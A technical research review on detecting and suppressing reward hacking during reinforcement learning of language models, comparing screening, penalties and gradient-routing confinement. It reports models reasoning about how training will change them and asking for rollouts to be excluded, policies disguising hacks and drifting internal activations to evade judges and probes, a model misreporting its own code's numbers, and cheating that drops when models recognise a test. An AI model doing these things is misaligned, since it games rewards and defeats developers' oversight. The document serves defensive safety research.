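Some recent models reason explicitly about how training will change them, which could make them more like the adversary in federated learning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found examples in transcripts from Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model occasionally considered whether training would reinforce what it was about to do, and took this into account when deciding how to act. They call this update-aware reasoning. It occurred even though nothing in the environments mentioned training or future models.

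The transcripts came from standard behavioural evaluations, not from the training of GLM-5.3, but OpenAI has seen the same kind of reasoning during reinforcement learning. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* lists cases where the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and others where it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. Sometimes the model asked for its outputs to be left out of training, or for a rollout to receive a negative reward.

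A policy's request to exclude a rollout from training might help a developer find hacks that the monitor missed. But granting such requests automatically would let the policy influence which rollouts train it. A dropped rollout has an effective advantage of 0, so a policy could use exclusion to protect a behaviour that training would otherwise weaken.

These models still lack much of what a federated attacker has. In particular, they have to guess the filter's rule, and they can guess wrong. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a model that reasoned elaborately about tests and rewards by the end of its reinforcement learning. A model may, for instance, correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience to any instruction. Højmark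 and Newman's best guess is that update-aware reasoning developed from this kind of reasoning about tests and rewards, and from reward-seeking.

It is also unclear whether any current model wants to undermine its training. GLM-5.3 appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that a model's reasoning during misaligned actions did not resemble the broad misalignment that other studies had found after training on bad behaviour. Højmark and Newman nevertheless warn that a misaligned model could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and pursue its own goals afterwards. A gradient filter would not prevent this, because the training rollouts would contain no hacks to remove.

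Selection is probably the more pressing concern for now, since it needs no reasoning and has already defeated filters in experiments. The possibility of update-aware reasoning is still a reason to search training rollouts for it, and Højmark and Newman recommend doing so throughout training, not only on the final model.

### A test protocol

A realistic test runs the filter during training and includes hacks the developer did not use to build the filter. The developer can list the known hacks in an environment, tune the filter on some of them, and hold out the others without reducing the reward they earn. The held-out hacks should use a different mechanism, not just different wording. If the policy almost never samples them, brief fine-tuning on examples can raise their rate to 1% or 2%, as in Countdown-Code. This fine-tuning makes the test harsher than ordinary training but much quicker.

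A separate check must then identify which rollouts are hacks. For code, this could combine tests that the policy cannot reach with an inspection of any changes to the test files. Neither the filter nor the people adjusting it should have access to the results until the runs are over, or the filter will end up tuned to the check.

The check should also examine what the code does rather than rely on the response's description of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first thought that graders had wrongly flagged some of the responses from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating, but found on closer inspection that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

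Prompts should not reveal that the run is a test, because a filter could look far more effective than it is if the policy hacks less whenever it recognises a test. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

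Several comparison runs make the results easier to interpret:

- Training with no filter shows which hacks spread by default.
- Dropping the same number of rollouts at random shows how much of the effect comes from having less data.
- Filtering with the hidden check shows the best result that dropping could achieve.
- Closing the loophole shows how much the policy could have learned honestly.

The developer should plot each type of hack separately, alongside accuracy on the real task. If the hacks used for tuning decline while a held-out type rises, the filter has shifted the hacking from one type to another. If all of them decline and accuracy stays flat, the policy may have stopped learning.

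A single run is not enough to test a filter. If a filter fails in one run out of four on average, there is a 42% chance of seeing no failure in three runs and a 10% chance of seeing none in eight. In Countdown-Code, performance collapsed in two of the three runs without a countermeasure, so even the baseline varied widely.

The runs also need to be long, because a rare hack can take over late. In the earlier example, making the uncaught hack ten times rarer delays when it takes the lead only from t = 5.5 to t = 9.0, but a test that ended at t = 6 would miss the rarer hack taking the lead. The test should last at least as long as the planned training run, and longer if missed hacks are still increasing at the end. Once the developer retrains the filter on a hack that got through, that hack no longer counts as held out, and the next test needs a new one.

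## Deciding what to do with a flagged rollout: drop, penalise or confine

Once a monitor has flagged a rollout, the training program can drop it (screening), lower its reward (a penalty), or confine its update to parameters that the developer will later delete. One variant of screening, used in GEOALIGN, replaces the dropped rollout with a copy of an unflagged one. The choice matters because a monitor's mistakes cause a different kind of damage under each option.

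### One group under each action

The group of 16 from earlier sections has two hacks, one honest success and 13 honest failures, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The table shows the advantages when a monitor flags exactly the two hacks.

| Action | Each hack | Honest success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.08 | +2.08 | −0.48 |
| Screening after computing advantages | 0 | +2.08 | −0.48 |
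| Screening before computing advantages | 0 | +3.61 | −0.28 |
| Penalty of 1 | −0.26 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| Penalty of 2 | −2.19 | +2.48 | +0.15 |

As the earlier calculation for this group showed, screening should come before normalisation, so that the hacks do not lower the honest success's advantage.

A penalty of 1 cancels the hack's reward, so a caught hack counts as a failure. If the group has no honest success, every reward is 0 and the update does nothing to discourage the hack. A penalty of 2 discourages the hack with or without an honest success, but it also lowers the group mean enough to give honest failures a small positive advantage.

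Suppose the monitor also flags two honest failures by mistake. Screening leaves 12 rollouts and the success gets an advantage of 3.32, so the mistake has little effect. With a penalty of 1, the two flagged failures drop to a reward of −1 and an advantage of −2.19, while the two hacks and the other 11 failures get +0.15. The update then most strongly discourages two honest attempts and slightly favours the hacks that the monitor caught.

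### The first Qwen3-4B comparison

Wong and colleagues have twice compared screening with penalties in the coding environment where a response can define its own run_tests(). In the first comparison, from December 2025, they trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps, with three runs per method, and set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. With no countermeasure, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and hacking rose from almost nothing to about 79% of responses.

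They used five monitors. One had perfect labels, and two had the same labels with some flipped at random to give 90% and 70% accuracy. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden activations, and the fifth was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge.

| Monitor | Hacking with a penalty | Hacking with screening | Coding ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% | 0.9% | Better than after training without the loophole |
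| 90% and 70% accurate | One of three runs at 90% hacked, for an average of 15% | More than with a penalty | Penalty cost more than screening |
| Probe | 0% | One of three runs hacked | Less loss than with the judge |
| Language-model judge | No large outbreak | Two of three runs hacked | Clear loss with both |

Hacking rose above 20% in four of the screening runs and only one of the penalty runs. But coding ability was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with a penalty from an equally accurate monitor (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

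The difference probably arises because GRPO applies one advantage to a whole response. If the program wrongly penalises an honest solution, the update also discourages the ordinary code in it, whereas wrongly dropping the solution only loses an example.

Dropping rollouts can still be dangerous. In one screening run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of all rollouts. Few were left in each batch, and few of those were correct solutions, so the hacks the probe missed dominated the update. Hacking can then become widespread within a few steps, even if the monitor is still accurate.

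The probe's penalty prevented hacking completely, although the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. The monitor with 90% accuracy did not prevent it completely. The probe may have detected something that precedes a hack, but three runs are too few to tell.

### Why removing every hack was not enough

The 0.9% left by perfect screening matters because it came from a slow rise during training. In the second round, from November 2026, Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps with ten random seeds. Hacking broke out in four of the ten runs with perfect screening, even though the program had removed every hack from every update.

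This happened because the definition of a hack was narrow and left out some responses that overwrite the tests. The monitor kept correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, as well as attempts that overwrote the tests and still failed them. In a run that Wong and colleagues examined, these two groups made up most of the rollouts that remained after screening. The policy kept learning to overwrite the tests, and the overwriting became a hack whenever its solution was wrong.

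A simple calculation suggests that screening can even cause the update to favour overwriting the tests. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts overwrite the tests, and 20% of solutions are correct in both groups. Two of the overwriting rollouts are then correct and eight are hacks, while 18 of the other 90 are correct. After the program drops the eight hacks, both remaining overwriting rollouts have earned the reward, compared with 20% of the others. The average reward is 20/92, or 0.22, so each of the two is 0.78 above average and the update favours overwriting.

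With a penalty of 1, the eight hacks stay in the batch with a reward of 0. Overwriting rollouts then average 0.2, the same as the rest, so the update neither encourages nor discourages overwriting. A larger penalty would discourage it. In practice, some overwriting attempts fail their own tests, which weakens the effect of screening, though evidently not always enough to cancel it.

A developer who uses screening should therefore flag overwriting even when the solution is correct. Wong and colleagues recommend pairing screening with a monitor that has a low threshold, so that it also catches attempted hacks, although this produces more false alarms.

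### When hacking still pays under a penalty

A penalty fails if hacking remains profitable on average. Let r be the share of hacks that the monitor flags, f the share of honest rollouts that it flags by mistake, and s the honest success rate. Let λ be the penalty, measured in units of the reward for a correct solution. A hack that always works earns 1 − λr on average and an honest attempt earns s − λf, so hacking pays better when

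s < 1 − λ(r − f)

The table applies this to two of the simulated monitors and two real ones from the second round. The real monitors' rates come from tests before training. The last column gives the smallest penalty at which hacking never has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt, however hard the problem.

| Monitor | r | f | Hacking pays if s is below (λ = 1) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
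| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 60% | 2.5 |
| Probe trained on other data | 51% | 10% | 59% | 2.4 |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 36% | 1.6 |

Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the training problems at the start and about 35% by the time hacking usually broke out. With the 90% monitor, honest attempts therefore get more reward on average than hacks by then, but not on the hardest problems. In the first-round run that failed with this monitor, hacks got an average reward of about 0.8 after penalties, while failed honest attempts mostly got 0.5 for code that compiled.

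A larger penalty closes this gap but takes more reward from each honest rollout flagged by mistake. One alternative is to give a flagged rollout the same reward as a failure, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Honest failures then lose nothing when the monitor flags them by mistake. Hacking has the higher expected reward only when s is below (1 − r)/(1 − f), which is 11% for the 90% monitor and 43% for the 70% monitor. Wong and colleagues did not include this variant in their comparison.

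The formula fails because it assumes all hacks are equally easy to catch. It favours the judge over the 70% monitor, but in training the 70% monitor suppressed hacks and preserved coding ability at least as well as the judge did. The monitor's errors were random, so the policy had no pattern to exploit.

### Ten runs show how penalties teach evasion

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a workshop paper on the earlier experiments, concluded that the best methods nearly matched training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. In the second round, however, most runs still hacked despite penalties from the new probe or the Qwen3 235B judge. Coding performance ended slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

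The new probe was a harder test than the old one because it was trained on data from other tasks involving deception, not from this loophole. A developer facing an unknown hack would also have no examples of it to train on. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs, and it suppressed hacking, including in runs with new seeds.

The policy evaded the judge by making its hacks look legitimate. With the judge's penalty, 29% of hacks had an explanation after the code, up from 5% without a monitor, and 21% printed labelled test cases, also up from 5%. These features were only weakly correlated with the judge's errors, so they explain at most part of the evasion. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 points on the same rollouts, so adding a second judge may not help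 much.

The policy evaded the probe in two stages. It first found hacks that the probe had always missed. Later its internal activations changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have using the original model's activations. Wong and colleagues call this representation drift, and it averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Drift can occur even if the policy never hacks. One run used a penalty from a probe with a low threshold, which flagged about 60% of rollouts at first. The penalty suppressed hacking completely, so by the end every flag had been a false alarm. But the share of hacks the probe caught in a stored test set fell from 89% to 48%. A developer watching only the outputs would have thought the run was a success and missed the probe's declining ability to detect hacks that might appear later.

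Screening stopped the drift entirely. This makes sense, because dropping a rollout doesn't directly train the policy to lower the probe's score. But hacks that the probe missed from the start could still spread, and screening gave no benefit with judges.

The strength of a penalty must be within a fairly narrow range. Penalties with a low weight, or from monitors that caught few hacks, did not suppress hacking at all. Wong and colleagues also tried a penalty proportional to the probe's score, with twice the weight of a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the policy stopped attempting the problems and wrote trivial programs, such as one that prints "Hello, world!". The probe was flagging many failed attempts that were not hacks, so a trivial program received a higher reward than a flagged attempt.

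Screening had mixed results in two other environments. In a medical chat task, where the hack is to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, a probe with screening, a lower threshold and easier training problems cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor. Hacking fell to the level seen in training without the loophole, and performance dropped by only 1.2 points. In a short-biography writing task, where the hack is to invent facts, a similar combination cut hacking by only 9 points, and a penalty would have done slightly better than screening.

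### Confining the update to removable parameters

Screening and penalties both favour the hacks the monitor misses. The alternative is to leave rewards unchanged and use the monitor only to decide which parts of the network each rollout updates. *Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation* (2024) introduced this idea for removing capabilities from a model. The method adds new components to the network, sends them the gradients from unwanted data, and deletes them after training.

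*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* adapts this to reward hacking with a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). It freezes the original model and adds two adapters, which are small sets of new neurons in every layer. One adapter stays in the final model and the other can be removed. For Qwen3-8B, the two together increase the parameter count by about 0.7%.

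Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy produces rollouts with both adapters switched on, and the monitor flags some of them. Their rewards do not change.
2. The program computes advantages, using only the unflagged rollouts in each group to calculate the mean.
3. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters. Flagged rollouts update only the removable one, with their gradients doubled.
4. The policy also produces some rollouts with the removable adapter switched off, in a separate environment that has no known loophole. These update only the adapter that stays.

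After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter.

The changed baseline in step 2 prevents a bias. Flagged rollouts usually have high rewards, so including them in the mean would make the average advantage negative for the rollouts that update the permanent adapter. In the group of 16, the mean of the 14 unflagged rewards is 1/14. GRAFT still divides by the standard deviation of all 16 rewards, which is 0.390. The honest success therefore gets an advantage of +2.38 and each failure gets −0.18, and these 14 advantages sum to zero. Each hack also gets +2.38, which the program doubles to 4.76 and applies only to the removable adapter.

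The doubling keeps the total push towards the hack roughly constant, since only one of the two adapters receives it. Without the doubling, training would reinforce detected hacks less than undetected ones, which would again steer the policy towards hacks that escape detection.

Routing also requires a correction to the optimiser. Adam, the standard choice, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's usual gradient size. If routing halved all the gradients that reach an adapter, Adam's estimate would soon halve too, restoring the original step size. GRAFT therefore computes this estimate from the gradients as they would have been without routing.

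The environment in step 4 is called an anchor. Without it, the program would never train the model in the form the developer will deploy, and the permanent adapter might depend on the removable one to produce sensible output.

### What GRAFT achieved with Qwen3-8B

The main test used the number puzzles described earlier, where the model can cheat by rewriting the test file and the monitor catches only tests that always pass. The anchor environment was a set of ordinary programming problems. The table shows accuracy on puzzles without the loophole and hack rate on puzzles with it.

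| Model | Accuracy | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 4.7% |
| GRAFT | 79.2% | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without anchors | 77.8% | 0.4% |

With both adapters on during training, up to 38% of the model's responses used tests that always pass. Removing one adapter eliminated nearly all of this behaviour. The monitor could not detect the other kinds of hack, but they never spread, whereas one of them had spread under a penalty.

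Two controls show that the routing matters. When the program updated both adapters on every rollout and then deleted one, accuracy was similar but the model still hacked in roughly 22% of responses. Training on the anchor problems alone did not teach the model to hack, but it barely improved performance on the puzzles.

The confinement partly carried over to tasks the model had not trained on. On programming problems with editable tests, the model hacked in 39.6% of responses with the removable adapter in place and 9.9% without it, close to the original 11.5%. Most of these hacks were hard-coded answers, which do not exist in the puzzle environment, so the adapter had learned something broader than one specific hack. But in four of five other prompt formats, the adapter had little effect on hacking, and removing it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

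Inoculation prompting is much simpler than GRAFT and sometimes works as well. It adds an instruction during training that invites the model to hack and removes it afterwards, so that the model associates hacking with the instruction. It needs no monitor during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the puzzle environment, found that two Qwen models hacked almost every time with such a prompt and almost never without it. In the GRAFT comparison, inoculation prompting reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When only half the puzzles had the loophole, though, it matched GRAFT on both hacking and accuracy.

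### Smaller models and a larger one

A broader test used SmolLM2 in six toy environments, each with a monitor that misses one form of a hack. GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method in the comparison and still improved the intended task. The anchors contained some hacks, since they came from the same environment, with a penalty on flagged rollouts. They made up a fifth of each batch, so the permanent adapter was partly trained against the monitor, which makes this a less pure test of confinement.

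Anchors mattered more here than in the puzzles. Without them, performance on the intended task fell to almost nothing in two environments and below the untrained model's in a third.

The researchers also tested GRAFT with monitors that missed detectable hacks at random, flagging only 50%, 25% or 10% of them. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every level, and hacking often fell substantially even at 10%. However, GRAFT's task performance was often worse than the penalty's.

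Results can depend heavily on which hacks the monitor can detect. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in the addition task, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time.

The largest test was a supervised one with Qwen3-32B, in which the labels identified only a random fifth of the hacks. After training, the researchers gave each model 99 new tasks and told it to look for ways to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30% of tasks, and a model trained without routing cheated on roughly 80%. The model trained on filtered data solved about as many tasks honestly as the GRAFT model.

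This shows strong suppression, but developers do not always want a model that ignores an instruction to look for loopholes. Without that instruction, the advantage mostly disappeared. Nearly every method hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run.

### Why undetected hacks might stay away

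The paper proposes three mechanisms. The best supported is that detected hacks leave little extra reward for undetected ones to earn. If the policy already earns full reward through a hack that the monitor detects, an undetected hack earns no more, so training does not shift the policy towards it. This is the baseline effect from the previous section, and it helps the developer here because GRAFT lets the detected hack keep the average reward high and removes the hack later.

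This cannot be the whole explanation, because in some of the toy environments the policy kept producing undetected hacks throughout training, and in the Qwen3-32B test the data were fixed.

A second possibility is that the removable adapter makes all hacks more probable, including those the monitor misses. The permanent adapter would then have less to learn from an undetected hack, because the full model would already assign it a higher probability. *Inoculation Adapters Improve upon Inoculation Prompting* applies this principle by training the rest of the model with an adapter present that already carries the unwanted behaviour. GRAFT did better than this method in the Qwen3-32B test, so letting the adapter keep learning during training seems to help.

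The remaining proposal is that undetected hacks mostly strengthen features that the removable adapter already has, which leaves less of the update for the permanent one. The evidence for this is weak. In exploratory toy experiments, gradient size did not differ much between the adapters.

### What confinement costs

Letting the policy hack during training uses up rollouts that could have taught it something useful. If it hacks every time, there are no honest solutions to reinforce. This happened in a harder version of the sorting task, where penalties did slightly better than GRAFT because they made honest sorting worthwhile again. Some useful skills may also end up in the removable adapter, because unflagged rollouts update both the adapter and the weights the developer keeps. Deleting the adapter then removes those skills along with the hacks.

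A hack-free anchor environment may be hard to find for the same reason that the developer needs a filter. The developer could use easier problems as anchors, because people can check them more thoroughly. A loophole in the anchors would be serious in reinforcement learning, where the permanent adapter could learn the hack and then produce more of it.

The reinforcement-learning experiments covered only tasks that end after a single response and models of at most 8 billion parameters. As the previous section noted, they also used simple monitors and environments where penalties fail. The results therefore do not show that confinement is better in general.

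### Matching the action to the monitor

A developer can combine the actions, for example by penalising rollouts that a reliable monitor flags and confining those that a less reliable one flags. The table gives a suggested starting point for each kind of monitor, with penalties as multiples of the reward for a correct solution.

| Accuracy and type of error | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, and also catches attempted hacks | Penalty slightly above 1 | Perfect-monitor penalties kept hacking near 0%, while perfect screening failed in four of ten runs |
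| About 90%, random errors | Penalty of at least 1.25 | Calculation; with a penalty of 1, one of three runs hacked |
| About 70%, random errors | Give flagged rollouts the reward of a failure, or screen if task ability matters more | Calculation; screening cost less coding ability |
| Probe that reads hidden activations | Screening with a low threshold | No representation drift, though hacks the probe misses can still spread |
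| Consistently misses one kind of hack | Confinement with anchors | Qwen3-8B and most toy environments |
| Few false alarms, but misses most hacks at random | Confinement with anchors | Toy environments and one Qwen3-32B run |
| Flags half or more of the honest rollouts | Improve the monitor or repair the environment first | Screening empties the batch, and strong penalties can stop the policy from attempting the task |

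## Running a filter at scale: memory, noise, rare hacks and long tasks

Almost every language-model experiment described so far used a model with at most 8 billion parameters and tasks that end after one response. Frontier developers train far larger models on tasks that can take hours. Memory is the first obstacle for a filter that compares gradients.

### Storing one gradient per rollout

At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient from one rollout of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, so a batch of 256 takes up 4.1 TB. Zhou and colleagues trained on machines with eight 80 GB GPUs each, and storing these gradients alone would require more than six such machines. Their largest batches had 1,536 rollouts, 16 for each of 96 prompts.

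| Parameters | Rollouts | Full gradients | Compressed to 8,192 values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 256 | 2.0 TB | 8.4 MB |
| 8 billion | 256 | 4.1 TB | 8.4 MB |
| 8 billion | 1,536 | 24.6 TB | 50 MB |
| 1 trillion | 1,536 | 3,072 TB | 50 MB |

The last column assumes a random projection, as in gradient fingerprints, with 4 bytes per value. The compressed size doesn't depend on the model's size. The projection adds a random error to each cosine similarity, typically about 1/√8,192, or 0.011.

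Arithmetic is less of a problem. Krum needs the distance between every pair of gradients, which is 32,640 pairs for 256 rollouts. Each distance takes about 2d operations for d parameters, and a common estimate for the backward pass, which computes the gradients, is 4d operations per token. For n rollouts of T tokens each, Krum's share of the backward pass is therefore

(n(n − 1)/2 · 2d) / (4d · nT) = (n − 1)/(4T)

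The overhead of computing the distances, relative to the backward pass, doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With 256 rollouts of 1,536 tokens, the distances add about 4% to the compute for the backward pass, and this percentage falls as responses get longer.

Moving the data is harder. In ordinary training on eight GPUs, each GPU can add up the gradients of its own 32 rollouts and send one 16 GB sum, for a total of 128 GB. Sending all 256 gradients separately means moving 32 times as much data.

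Compression can itself take a lot of compute. Multiplying a full gradient by a dense random matrix with 8,192 rows takes 2 × 8,192 × d operations, which is 2.7 times the backward pass for a 1,536-token response. A faster method adds each gradient entry, with a random sign, to one of 8,192 running sums chosen at random. This takes about one addition per parameter and still preserves dot products on average. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by computing gradients only for adapters in five layers, a few million values in total.

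Compressed gradients are enough for rules that use only distances, lengths and dot products, such as Krum, SEVER and FLTrust. The median and the trimmed mean need each gradient's actual value for every parameter.

### Training software adds up gradients early

Standard training software never produces a separate gradient for each rollout. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. If token t has input a_t, and δ_t is the gradient with respect to the layer's output for that token, then the gradient for W is

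Σ δ_t a_tᵀ

where the sum covers every token of every rollout that the GPU is processing. The GPU computes this sum as one matrix multiplication, so the rollouts are already mixed together in the result.

Two further techniques add up gradients over the rest of the batch. Gradient accumulation splits a batch into pieces that fit in memory and adds each piece's gradient to a running total. With sharding, which Zhou and colleagues use, each GPU stores only part of the model. The GPUs combine their gradients after the backward pass through each part, and each keeps the total for the part it stores.

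A developer could apply a robust rule to the sums from individual GPUs, but hacks would contaminate too many of them. If each sum covers 32 rollouts, a hack rate of 1% leaves at least one hack in 28% of the sums, and a rate of 10% leaves at least one in 97%.

A better option is to process one rollout at a time. The program saves a compressed copy of each gradient and adds the full gradient to a running total. After the filter flags rollouts, the program recomputes their gradients and subtracts them from the total. If the filter flags 5% of rollouts, this adds about 5% to the compute needed for the update. Processing short responses one by one also uses GPUs less efficiently.

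This shortcut doesn't work if screening comes before normalisation, because removing one rollout changes the advantages of the others in its group. If the filter flags 5% of rollouts evenly across prompts, 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one flagged rollout, and the program has to recompute those groups.

Some methods avoid the problem because they don't need a separate gradient for each rollout. A monitor that reads text or hidden states can flag rollouts before the backward pass. GRAFT needs only two gradient sums, one for flagged rollouts and one for the rest. Projection onto trusted directions uses only the total gradient.

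### Noise in high dimensions

Individual rollout gradients can be almost at right angles to each other even when they contain the same useful signal. Suppose each honest gradient is a shared signal g plus independent noise R times as long as g. The expected cosine similarity between two of them is then about

1/(1 + R²)

With R = 10, this is 0.0099, which is smaller than the typical compression error of 0.011. So a filter that compared pairs of compressed gradients could barely distinguish two rollouts that share a signal from two unrelated ones.

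Comparing each rollout with an average works much better than comparing rollouts in pairs. The cosine between one rollout and the average of the other 255 is about 0.084, nearly eight times the compression error. This favours methods that use a batch average or a trusted reference over those that use pairwise distances, although a batch average can contain a direction that many hacks share.

When gradients are nearly at right angles, the squared distance between two of them is about the sum of their squared lengths, so Krum selects one of the shortest gradients. That gradient usually comes from an ordinary failure, as in the earlier group of 16.

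For coordinate-wise rules, the factor of √d in the worst-case error is about 89,000 for 8 billion parameters and 1 million for a trillion. Training only adapters with 3 million parameters reduces it to about 1,700, which is still large.

Comparing rollouts only with others from the same prompt removes the differences between tasks but leaves very few rollouts to compare. Zhou and colleagues use groups of 16 for mathematics and 8 for dialogue. In a group of 8, a single hack makes up 12.5% of the contributions, and so does a single honest success.

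Comparing rollouts across the whole batch gives the filter more data but mixes different tasks. If 96 prompts come from 96 environments, each environment supplies about 1% of the batch. A filter that drops the most unusual 1% could remove every rollout from one legitimate environment, and would do so again whenever that environment appeared.

### False alarms when hacks are rare

Suppose 0.1% of rollouts are hacks, and a filter catches 95% of hacks but flags 5% of honest rollouts. Out of 100,000 rollouts, 100 are hacks. The filter catches 95 of them and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 honest rollouts. Its precision, the share of flagged rollouts that are hacks, is 95/5,090, or 1.9%.

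Hack rates this low are realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often models cheated successfully during reinforcement learning in a large family of coding environments. An episode counted if the model obtained answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials and was rewarded for it. Claude Opus 4.8 judged a sample of episodes from every training step. The rate was 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1.

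The table shows precision for a filter that catches 95% of hacks.

| Hack rate | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 1.1% | 5.4% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 0.44% | 7.7% | 30% | 81% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |

The harm from low precision depends on what happens to flagged rollouts. Dropping a random 5% of honest rollouts increases the noise in the average by only about 3%, which is worth accepting to remove most of the hacks. But a filter that flags unusual gradients makes systematic mistakes. If honest successes on hard problems make up 2% of the batch, a false-alarm rate of 5% is high enough for the filter to remove all of them. Penalizing flagged rollouts is even riskier than dropping them, because at a hack rate of 0.1% it would punish about 53 honest rollouts for every hack.

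Failed attempts at cheating make filtering harder. On environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, Anthropic's judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. If 20% of episodes contain an attempt and 0.06% contain a rewarded one, only about one attempt in 330 is rewarded. A filter that dropped every attempt would discard at least a fifth of the data. Dropping only attempts with a positive advantage avoids most of this loss.

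Rare hacks also make clustering difficult. At a hack rate of 0.1%, 77% of batches of 256 rollouts contain no hacks. In the fingerprint method, the judge inspects 16 examples per cluster, and collecting 16 hacks at this rate takes about 16,000 rollouts, or more than 60 steps. The policy may have changed considerably by then.

A second check can raise precision with moderate extra compute. If a stronger monitor with the same error rates reviews the 5,090 flagged rollouts, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, it still flags about 90 hacks and 250 honest rollouts, which raises precision to 27%. The independence assumption is optimistic, since Wong and colleagues found that several judges became less accurate on the same rollouts.

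Anthropic searched in two stages for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) it flagged. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as severe. It did not label reward hacking, but it shows that a first stage that takes little compute makes it feasible to examine very large collections.

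### Short hacks in long tasks

A hack may take up only a few dozen tokens in a trajectory of 100,000. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* found that ordinary tokens could obscure a planted behaviour even in short responses, and the effect becomes much stronger as tasks get longer.

Suppose every token's gradient has the same length and is at right angles to the others. If m of the T tokens belong to the hack, the cosine between the whole trajectory's gradient and the hack's part is √(m/T). If two trajectories contain exactly the same hack and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between their gradients is m/T. The table uses a hack of 50 tokens.

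| Trajectory length | Cosine with the hack's part | Cosine between two trajectories with the same hack |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

When each gradient is compressed to 8,192 values, the similarity between two hacks is well above the compression error for 500-token trajectories but far below it for 100,000-token ones. The update from a long trajectory can still reinforce the hack at full strength, because every token gets the same advantage. Dividing the update by the response length, as the full GRPO objective does, weakens its effect on the hack and on the honest tokens equally.

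The useful signal in honest reasoning may be similarly concentrated. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in models trained with GRPO and two other algorithms, only a small fraction of token positions carry this signal. A gradient for a whole trajectory therefore poorly summarizes what the policy learns from it.

One remedy is to score and reward shorter segments. *WEFT* (2026) does this for agents that use software tools. It divides a task into smaller tasks, one per turn, each with its own automatic check. Training then works as follows:

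1. At each turn, the policy produces a group of alternative segments, all starting from the same history and the same state of the environment.
2. The checker gives each segment a reward of 1 or 0, and the program normalises the rewards within that group.
3. If a detector finds an undesirable pattern in a segment, the program removes any positive credit for it.
4. The program picks one successful segment at random, or a failed one if none succeeded, and continues the task from there.

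A hack in one turn then affects only the advantages for that turn.

This method requires tasks with steps that a program can check separately, and an environment that can return to an exact earlier state. It could also miss hacks that span several turns. An agent might copy an answer file in one turn, which looks harmless, and use it ten turns later. Longer trajectories also produce more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags each honest segment with 5% probability, independently of the others, 64% of honest trajectories with 20 segments will contain at least one false alarm. The program should therefore drop only the flagged segment, not the whole trajectory.

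Monitors that read text also have trouble with long tasks. The evaluation runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. When Anthropic later tested new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, those that read the model's reasoning would have missed one. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, so the monitors judged that no real harm was occurring. A monitor for reward hacking could make the same mistake if it relies on the policy's explanation of its actions.

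### Cheaper scores and how far they have scaled

For gradient fingerprints, the biggest reduction in runtime comes from using fewer parameters. With Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues report a runtime of 120 minutes using all parameters, 10.2 minutes using adapters in every layer, and 2.82 minutes using adapters in five layers. Restricting the adapters to five layers also raised the F1 score by 4 to 10 percentage points.

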